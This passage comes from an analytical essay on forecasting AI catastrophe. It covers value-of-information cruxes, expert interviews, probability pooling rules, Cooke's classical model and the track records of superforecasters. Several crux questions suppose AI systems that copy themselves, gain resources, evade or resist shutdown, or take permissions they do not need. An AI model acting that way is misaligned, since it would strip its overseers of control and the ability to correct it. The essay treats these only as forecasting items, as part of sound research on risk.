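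Under the averaging rule, each person expects their own credence to stay the same on average. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow the gap between two people only if they disagree about how likely it is. An organizer can screen for this by first asking both sides for the probability of a yes, which takes much less time than asking for conditional forecasts.

### Interviewing experts for warning signs

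People on forecasting platforms choose questions for many reasons, so popular questions about AI are not necessarily informative. McCaslin and colleagues tried to find more informative ones by interviewing 24 people for about an hour each. After stating a credence in human extinction from AI by 2100, each interviewee named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some date and would raise that credence a lot. They picked the best event, gave a new credence assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram of events that lead toward or away from the outcome. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

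A team of writers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with clear resolution rules. Eight skilled forecasters, all skeptical about extinction from AI, spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick answers and other criteria to narrow the list, and the forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. In the end, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and the ten that had attracted the most users on Metaculus and Manifold.

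Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

| Question | Source | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
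| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027 | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a strict Turing test, settling a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | Platforms | 0.27% |

The factor of nine applies to a shortlist, not to a typical interview question. The eight people who rated the shortlist had also helped choose it, while the comparison questions were selected for popularity. A fairer comparison would filter both sets in the same way. The averages also depend heavily on individual raters. If one of the eight rates a question at 25% of the maximum and the others rate it at 0.5%, the average is 3.6%. McCaslin and colleagues report that the second question in the table benefited from one very favorable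 opinion, and that at least one rater learned little or nothing from every question.

The filter may also have removed good questions. As a check, the researchers kept one question resolving by 2030, about AI systems making purchases on their own, that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. A separate group of concerned experts rated the shortlist, and this question came second among the 2030 questions.

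The top question is informative, but its answer would come late. By the time AI has killed large numbers of people and governments have failed to respond, the world is already well on the way to the outcome in question. The runner-up would give an earlier warning. It resolves to yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep 5% of adults from voting in a national election. Because even a high-scoring question about 2050 doesn't help anyone who must decide in 2027, organizers generally have to give up some informativeness to get answers sooner.

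The method is labor-intensive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work. They found that interviewees tended to name dramatic, improbable events, and the researchers regretted not asking how likely each event was. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a small 2023 test that gives some support to using models. People at a forecasting conference wrote cruxes for questions such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. Other attendees rated these cruxes and ones written by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, they found the model's cruxes more informative.

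### The cruxes of the two camps

The 2023 adversarial collaboration produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent around ten minutes each on 33 of them and an hour each on four. The table gives each group's median answers for a selection, all with deadlines around 2030.

| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Share of maximum VOI, concerned | Share of maximum VOI, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
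| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts agree that someone has solved alignment in principle | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
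| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters see at least a 90% chance of extinction-capable technology by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0.00% |

Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated this as a sign that new evidence would have appeared, which is reasonable. But the crux doesn't identify that evidence, so it gives researchers nothing to investigate. A change of mind in one group would also have little effect on the other. The median skeptic's estimate would not change at all if the alignment researchers became less worried.

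The finding about self-copying AI was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting the ten-minute and one-hour versions together. But concerned participants disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Some thought it would show that danger was closer than they had believed, while others would be reassured that evaluators could catch the problem by 2030.

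The two sides could also bet on their different expectations. The median skeptic gave the finding a 1% chance and so expected to learn very little from it. If the concerned group's probabilities are right, the skeptics should expect to learn about 120 times as much as they think.

Six questions had no value for the median participant in either group, including some that feature constantly in public debate:

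- Will the US economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030?
- Will AI alone write five published review articles and five top-ten apps?
- Will the US government require testing of AI systems before deployment?
- Will AI become a much higher priority for one US party than for the other?
- Will at least four peer-reviewed studies show AI models pursuing instrumentally useful goals?
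- Will 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scholars agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue self-preservation and resources?

A question can score zero here even if its topic is relevant. Growth of 4% was too ordinary to reveal much, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Transformative growth, meaning a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 15%, scored 8.93% of the maximum with the concerned group, though that question runs until 2070. The order of the scores also means little outside the top few. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly redrew their small groups at random and found that most of the skeptics' ranking was noise.

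### One crux that has come true

The question about mathematics was whether any one of the Collatz conjecture, Hilbert's unsolved problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems would be solved by 2030. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians confirmed the 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof the next day. Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium Prize problems, and the Riemann hypothesis is also on Hilbert's list.

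The criteria required AI to be "responsible" for the solution, meaning that people had found its key pieces by prompting an AI system. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy would decide. There is some room for argument about the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the proof. But a suggestion without which the proof would have failed is surely a key piece, and to answer no, the panel would also have to reject Navier-Stokes. In substance, the crux has resolved to yes, more than three years early.

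By their own forecasts, neither group should have changed its view much. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it did not, while the skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. The concerned group apparently expected to be slightly less worried if AI solved the problem, but each figure is a separate median, so the difference may not reflect how any one participant expected to update.

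Reactions in 2026 were less calm. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams raises the opposing possibility that the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A proxy question can resolve clearly without advancing the argument it stood for. Both accept the proof, but they disagree about what mathematical ability implies for everything else, which was also the disputed step in 2023.

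The date of a yes can also affect how far a participant should update. Williams reports that superforecasters in a recent LEAP survey gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. A stated P(U | C) is an average over all the ways C might happen, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a participant thought in 2023 that a yes would most likely come in 2029 from a narrow mathematical tool, which would put her credence in U at 18%. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would instead come years earlier, amid a rush of other results, which would put her credence at 28%. Her answer in 2023 was therefore 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 28% = 20%. If the early case is what happened, she should now be at 28%, which is consistent with that answer.

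Most of the other cruxes have deadlines around 2030, and many of them can resolve to yes early but to no only at the end. Anyone who updates only on resolved questions will therefore see too many yeses. The absence of an event before the deadline is also evidence. If Yael thought the evaluators' finding was equally likely to come at any time before the deadline, and half the period passed without it, her probability for it should fall from 31.5% to about 19%. Her credence in catastrophe should then fall from 22.9% to about 21.5%.

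### Do people update as they said they would?

Only the first half of a conditional forecast can be checked soon. By 2031 we can compare Yael's 31.5% with what the evaluators found, but her 30.5% for catastrophe after a yes depends on events up to 2100. VOI uses both numbers to measure what a person thinks would change her mind, and she may be wrong about that as well as about AI.

The collaboration provides some evidence that people misjudge what would change their forecasts. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political reaction to GPT-4, one from 60% to 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent. Wording may partly explain it, since the cruxes named particular policies and the participants were reacting to a general change in political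 mood. In that case, the cruxes did not cover what these participants cared about.

Conditional forecasts can also change with a little more thought. One crux was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After thinking for about ten minutes, the concerned group gave a median probability of 37% that catastrophe would follow such disasters. After about an hour, the median was 17%. The disasters had gone from raising the group's forecast of catastrophe to slightly lowering it, perhaps because they would frighten governments into acting. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

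People may also picture different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with pointing out that someone who expects dangerous AI will take "an AI resists being shut down" to mean something frightening, while a skeptic imagines an incident that barely meets the criteria. The two could give very different conditional forecasts even if they would react identically to any actual event. Asking them separately about two or three specific incidents would show whether they had pictured different events.

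McCaslin and colleagues propose following up as questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether forecasters update as they had expected to. Researchers could try this earlier with the mathematics crux by asking the 22 participants for their current credences and how much of any change they attribute to the mathematical results. A single crux would prove little, because so much else has happened since 2023. A better test would use dozens of resolved cruxes and check whether people changed their credences more in response to the ones they had called important.

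Until then, it is safest to use VOI to choose questions, not to forecast how opinion will change. Scores for separate cruxes also can't be added. Two questions that each capture 2% of the maximum VOI may capture only 2% together if they nearly always resolve the same way, or more than 4% if each makes the other more informative. This is why McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions.

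### Cruxes for the power-seeking claim

All these scores measure how much an answer bears on catastrophe, so they don't carry over to the running example about power-seeking. A war between major powers might double someone's estimate of catastrophe without giving them any evidence about what AI systems tend to do. An organizer has to ask forecasters again, with the power-seeking claim as the ultimate question.

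This calculation works even though the claim will never resolve. In the second of the three narrower versions of the claim, a laboratory leaves out all training meant to curb power-seeking and counts how often the model takes permissions it doesn't need. If a respondent assigns 60% to the general claim, gives this test a 30% chance of a yes, and would move to 80% after a yes, she must move to 51% after a no. The test is then worth 5.6% of the maximum, about as much as the median concerned participant's own best crux for catastrophe.

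"The maximum" is harder to interpret for a conceptual claim than for extinction, where it means knowing whether extinction happens. An oracle for a conceptual claim would also have to decide what "by default" means, which no experiment can do. If a respondent is at 60% because she is sure how AI systems behave but unsure whether "by default" describes that behavior, every experimental crux will have zero value for her. A row of zeros may therefore mean that the claim needs clearer wording, not that she is closed to evidence.

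The collaboration's two zero-value questions about instrumental convergence show other ways a question can fail. One concerned participant thought that examples of AI models pursuing instrumental goals would not be very hard to produce, so they would show little. Another complained that everything depended on who judged what counted as a demonstration. Questions about single incidents have a similar weakness, because one incident can settle them without showing a general tendency. For example, one of the skeptics' cruxes was whether a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power at least once, and opening a bank account on its own counted as power-seeking.

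It helps to reverse the conditional and ask how likely this result is if the claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false. The respondent's answers imply 40% and 15%, so a yes is 2.7 times as likely if the claim is true, which makes it moderate evidence. A skeptic who accepts these two figures but starts at 10% should move to 23% after a yes and 7% after a no. If he thinks a yes is just as likely when the claim is false, perhaps because any model trained on office work will collect permissions, the two can investigate that disagreement before anyone runs the test.

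## Combining the answers into one figure

A survey produces a list of probabilities, but readers usually see one number calculated from it. Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The combined figure could be anything from 0.9% to 15.2%, depending on the rule used.

Two of the rules below use odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean of the five odds is the fifth root of their product, which is 0.042, or a probability of 4.0%. Extremizing pushes a pooled figure further toward 0% or 100%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power such as 1.5.

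| Rule | Result | If the 50% were 90% | If the 0.1% were one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| The same, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

High answers dominate the mean, which is why the mean was well above the median at the 2026 safety summit. Low answers can greatly lower the geometric mean of odds.

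### What each rule assumes

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean. Suppose one of the five people has weighed all the evidence correctly and the other answers add nothing, but you can't tell who that person is. Each answer then has a one in five chance of being right, and the mean is the best estimate. The mean also keeps probabilities consistent. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to the other two, the geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. An organizer could scale the figures so that they add up to 100%, but then the probability of one outcome would depend on whether the survey had asked about the others.

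In an example from a commenter on the essay, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which is far too high and would make the ticket well worth buying. The median gives a sensible answer here because it doesn't depend on how far the tenth answer is from the others. But that is a flaw when the outliers are right. If three people say 0.1% and two who have seen proof of a coming disaster say 99%, the median is 0.1%.

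The geometric mean of odds treats every doubling of the odds as equally important, whether it takes someone from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 10% to 18%. This makes sense if people give extreme answers only when they have strong evidence. Another commenter simulated experts who watched the same evidence arrive but stopped at different times. Averaging the logarithms of their odds, which is the same rule, worked better than averaging their probabilities, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched for longer. The rule also did better on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with an average logarithmic penalty of 0.370, compared with 0.381 for the median and 0.392 for the mean. All three methods gave more weight to recent forecasts.

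An answer near zero doesn't always have the most evidence behind it, though. In an example from the same essay, two experts estimate the probability of a particular sequence of 20 coin flips, one at about one in a million and the other at 10%. The expert who says 10% is claiming special knowledge, although her number is less extreme. Whether 0.1% or 50% is the bolder claim about AI depends on what someone should believe before looking at the evidence, and people disagree about that too.

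Sometimes every rule for combining probabilities fails. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, describe a hypothesis with two rivals, all three equally likely at first. One expert has ruled out one rival, and another expert has ruled out the other. Both now give the hypothesis 50%, so the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 50%, even though the experts' combined knowledge shows that it is true. The experts need to tell each other what they know, because seeing each other's numbers may not be enough. If they see only the numbers, they will move to 100% if they assume they have ruled out different things, stay at 50% if they assume they have ruled out the same thing, and settle on 69% if they think every degree of overlap is equally likely.

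### Why extremizing works, and why nobody can tune it here

Extremizing is a rough correction for this problem. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains it with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen one flip land heads should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If two experts saw the same flip, their pooled answer should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, it should be 3/4. That moves the odds of heads from 2 to 3, as raising them to a power of 1.58 would.

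Most groups of forecasters fall between these cases. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a team working closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. On questions that resolve, an analyst can find the right amount by trial and error. A power of 1.55 reduced the penalty on the Metaculus questions from 0.370 to 0.350, but a power of 2.5 raised it to 0.387 on a slightly smaller set of those questions.

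*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes two ways to choose a pooling rule. An analyst can fit it to past events with known outcomes, or derive it from a model of what information each forecaster has. AI catastrophe has no known outcomes to fit the rule to, and nobody knows how much of the respondents' evidence overlaps. For the five answers, a power of 1.5 gives 0.9%, a power of 2 gives 0.2% and a power of 2.5 gives 0.04%. An analyst who used a power from Metaculus would be assuming that people who disagree about AI have as much separate evidence as people who forecast elections, but many of them have read the same few essays.

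Even the direction in which to extremize is uncertain. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes extremizing as pushing the average away from the prior, the probability that everyone started from. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. If they started at 50%, both found evidence against the claim, and their combined estimate should be 10%. If they started at 10%, both found evidence for it, and their combined estimate should be 50%. Raising odds to a power assumes a prior of 50%. At the same strength of 1.5, the five answers give 0.9% under that assumption but 7.9% with a prior of 1%. Since people disagree about the prior for AI catastrophe, it is better not to extremize.

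### Cooke's classical model

These rules weight everyone's answers equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to people who do well on test questions, whereas the surprisingly popular rule uses the answers themselves to identify a knowledgeable minority.

The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. One study asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. For each question, an expert gives a number she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle estimate, and a number she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

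The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit those percentages. If there are N test questions, and a share s of the true values falls in a bin that should contain a share p, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four bins.

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For example, an expert who answers ten questions and has one true value below her range, one above it and four in each of the two middle bins scores 0.83. An overconfident expert with three below, three above and two in each middle bin scores 0.002.

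The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. Doubling the score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, but experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast its best score on the test questions, then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

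Since calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, one or two people often receive nearly all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions, and only two, both surgical residents, had calibration scores above 0.05. Together they received 93% of the weight. The estimated risk of death within 30 days then ranged from 11.9% to 50.8% across the cases described, compared with 20.7% to 62.7% under equal weights.

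### How well the weights perform

A fair test of the weights requires questions that weren't used to set them. The events a study is about seldom resolve in time, so researchers set the weights using some of the test questions and check them on the rest.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that early comparisons of performance weights with equal weights gave mixed results. Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but not in a later set of 40. All these tests left out one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke argue that this is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight in the pooled forecast for that question.

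Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and 20% to check them. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better that often would be about one in five million.

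The winner was the method with the higher product of calibration and information. Performance weights produced narrower ranges but slightly worse calibration, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Much of the benefit came from asking experts for ranges at all. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' middle estimates, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they pooled the full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. The typical error was therefore only about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights.

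The differences between experts are real, though. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If good scores were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that calibration scores can be misleading when test questions have a common cause. If political violence surges around the world, an expert who did not expect it will be wrong about every region, and the model will count that one mistake many times. In three studies with questions of this kind, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In the study of political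 violence, all 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet one of them received 98% of the weight. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights without a cutoff clearly beat equal weights on new questions, but with the usual cutoff they did little or no better.

### Test questions for AI risk

Test questions about AI are easy to write. An organizer could ask about next year's cybercrime losses, the revenue of the leading laboratories or the best score on a new benchmark. But the answers all depend on how fast AI improves, so 30 such questions might be worth far fewer independent ones. Calleo calculates that if every pair of test questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after accounting for what the expert knows, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions.

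A more serious problem is that accuracy on these questions, like accuracy on LEAP's cybercrime forecasts, doesn't test anyone's judgment about catastrophe. The weights would still determine the combined figure. Suppose two of the five people share 93% of the weight equally and the other three share the rest equally. The weighted mean is 2.3% if those two said 0.1% and 1%, but 33% if they said 20% and 50%.

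Better test questions would resemble the judgments people disagree about. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about whether governments would respond to a warning, so an organizer could ask how long governments took to tighten rules after little-known industrial accidents. For the power-seeking claim, a laboratory could withhold the results of 20 experiments and ask respondents to predict how often the models took permissions they did not need. Both sets of questions would test relevant knowledge, but they would not show who is right about systems far more capable than today's. An expert who gives good ranges for quantities may also be poor at giving probabilities for one-off events.

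Murray and colleagues use simple calibration exercises to give domain experts practice in estimating probabilities, which seems a reasonable use of such exercises. An organizer who also wants to weight people by their scores on the exercises should publish both the weighted and unweighted results, and report the largest weight any one person received.

### When opinion has two peaks

Suppose 20 people answer, and each says either 0.1% or 20%, which were roughly the final estimates of the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

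| People at 0.1% | People at 20% | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 15 | 15.0% | 20% | 5.9% |

Nobody in the group believes that the risk is 10% or 1.6%, and the pooled figures depend on how many members are skeptics. The median is especially unstable, since it is 0.1% if 11 of the 20 are skeptics and 20% if nine are.

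Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges for a quantity can also mislead. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is very unlikely to contain the true value. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps a peak in each expert's range.

*bayprior* (2026), a software package for combining expert opinion in statistical analyses, reports how much two experts' distributions overlap. It warns that when they barely overlap, pooling may hide a genuine disagreement that analysts should report separately. For single probabilities, an organizer can plot the answers on a log-odds scale and look for a gap, because a percentage scale puts 0.1% and 1% in almost the same place.

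In a small sample, a gap between the high and low answers is weak evidence of two camps, and any list can be split into a high half and a low half. The case for reporting groups separately is much stronger if the organizer recruited them separately, or if they give different reasons or understood the question differently. The report should then give each group's size, median and range, and leave out the overall median. If the answers are widely spread without a clear gap, like the five at the start, an overall median and the full list of answers describe them well enough.

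### When a decision needs one number

Some decisions don't require the groups to agree on a probability. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of damage but rank the available measures in the same order. If both groups think that a dollar spent on security does more good than a dollar spent on testing, a funder can choose between them without a pooled figure.

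A government deciding whether a measure is worth its cost does need one. If a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and the government gives weight w to the possibility that a credence p is the right one, its expected loss is

L × the sum of w × p.

The sum is a weighted mean of the credences. With equal weights, the mean of the five answers is 15.2%, and a government that used the geometric mean of odds instead would act as if the expected loss were about a quarter as large. The weights don't have to be equal. If officials read the reasons and conclude that the person who said 50% probably misunderstood the question, they might give that answer 2% of the weight and divide the rest equally, which lowers the mean to 7.4%. Officials who see the answers as evidence rather than as rival candidates for the truth could reasonably pool the odds and adopt the result as their own credence.

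Experts' answers should be converted into the quantity the decision depends on before they are averaged. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% a year and another at 0.05% a year. The average is about 2.5% a year, which implies an 8% chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe. But the first expert's figure implies a 0.6% chance and the second's implies 95%, so someone who gives them equal weight should put the chance at 48%.

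With two camps, it can help to work backward from the decision. Suppose a measure is worth taking if the risk is above 1%, and one camp puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 20%. The weighted mean passes 1% once the more concerned camp gets more than about 4.5% of the weight. Officials can then ask whether that camp's arguments deserve that much weight, without settling on an exact probability or counting the people on each side.

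## Checking the track record

According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers checked forecasts made hours to years ahead on about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

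This is strong evidence that crowds can give sensible probabilities for ordinary events, but small probabilities are much harder to check. Suppose one group gives each of a series of independent disasters a 0.1% chance and another group gives each a 1% chance. About 330 disasters in a row would have to not happen before the evidence favored the lower figure by 20 to 1. AI catastrophe is a single case, so if one person gives it a 0.1% chance by 2030 and another gives it 1%, reaching 2030 without one will favor the first estimate by a factor of only 1.009.

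Old long-range forecasts often don't help either. Open Philanthropy found that many were too imprecise to score, and even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if nobody reliably measures the variable any more. The remaining evidence is indirect: short-run forecasts by people who also forecast extinction, predicted dates for AI milestones, long-range forecasts about politics, and mathematical conjectures that someone eventually settled.

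### The tournament's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to the AI progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
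|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probability for the whole set would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as one outcome rather than four, the evidence favors the experts by a factor of only about three.

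The olympiad question also exaggerates the error. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won by then. Without this question, the averages are still low, at 12.2% for superforecasters and 30% for experts.

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, so they were more accurate than experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

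Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore give no general reason to prefer either superforecasters or experts, though they give some reason to prefer experts on the pace of AI.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or variables that move slowly. That success doesn't make them good guides to extinction, because the no-change rule gives every unprecedented disaster a probability of zero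 and would be right until one happened.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat trend extrapolation. This supports pooling forecasts when people's errors partly cancel. It is less reassuring about AI forecasts, where most people erred in the same direction.

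### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants did not all give low probabilities of extinction, or all high ones, so their accuracy doesn't give readers a reason to trust one end of the range over the other.

Participants who predicted events more accurately did not tend to give lower extinction figures. This undercuts the argument that the lower figures must be right because better forecasters hold them. It also weakens the case for trusting the lower figures given by participants who best predicted other people's answers.

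The null result doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to extinction. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction. A more serious problem is that 38 questions, several of them closely related, give a noisy measure of anyone's skill. Suppose skilled forecasters really do see less risk, with a correlation of −0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in accuracy scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is then

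−0.3 × √0.2 = −0.13,

which a tournament of this size could not reliably tell apart from zero. Recruiting more people would reduce the sampling error, but only more questions would make the scores a better measure of skill.

Even a perfect measure of short-run accuracy would not test anyone's judgment about extinction. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will at least test forecasts over a longer horizon. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

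LEAP will also provide more data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify the panelists who were most accurate about AI benchmarks and look at what else they believe. That comparison would be more relevant than one based on hydrogen prices, although a panelist who made one lucky guess about the speed of AI could still appear to have a general skill.

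### Predicted dates for AI milestones

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years (by about 2045), and to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years (by about 2050).

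Both milestones came about two decades early. OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September. A month later, according to Williams, it released 706 significant results at once. Under the survey's definition, a task was feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of choosing to try, so both milestones were probably met even earlier.

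A missed median does not prove bad calibration, though. If the chance of success had been the same every year, a median of 27 years would have implied about a 7% chance of success within the first three. Events with a 7% chance should happen only occasionally, however, and the mathematics milestones fit the pattern of the XPT's AI questions.

The dates also depend heavily on how the researchers asked for them. Half the respondents gave the probability of success by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which success would reach certain probabilities. For AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first format implied a median wait of 34 years and the second 17. Grace and colleagues gave the formats equal weight, so the published dates combine two sets of answers that may differ widely.

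The combined forecasts have also been unstable over time. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date for AI that could do every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and forecasters should revise their views after surprising news, but a change of 13 years shows that the earlier date deserved little confidence.

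Checking the dates in 2026 is unfair because it can show that a forecast of 2050 was too late, but not that it was too early. For example, respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house after 17 years, and it may take 30. A better test would calculate the probability respondents gave to AI succeeding at each of the 39 tasks by the end of 2026, then score all the forecasts together. That would count the tasks AI still can't do along with the famous ones it can.

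Forecasters sometimes overestimate benchmark scores, too. In December 2024, a forecaster for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025. The predictions were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

### A Millennium problem within a year

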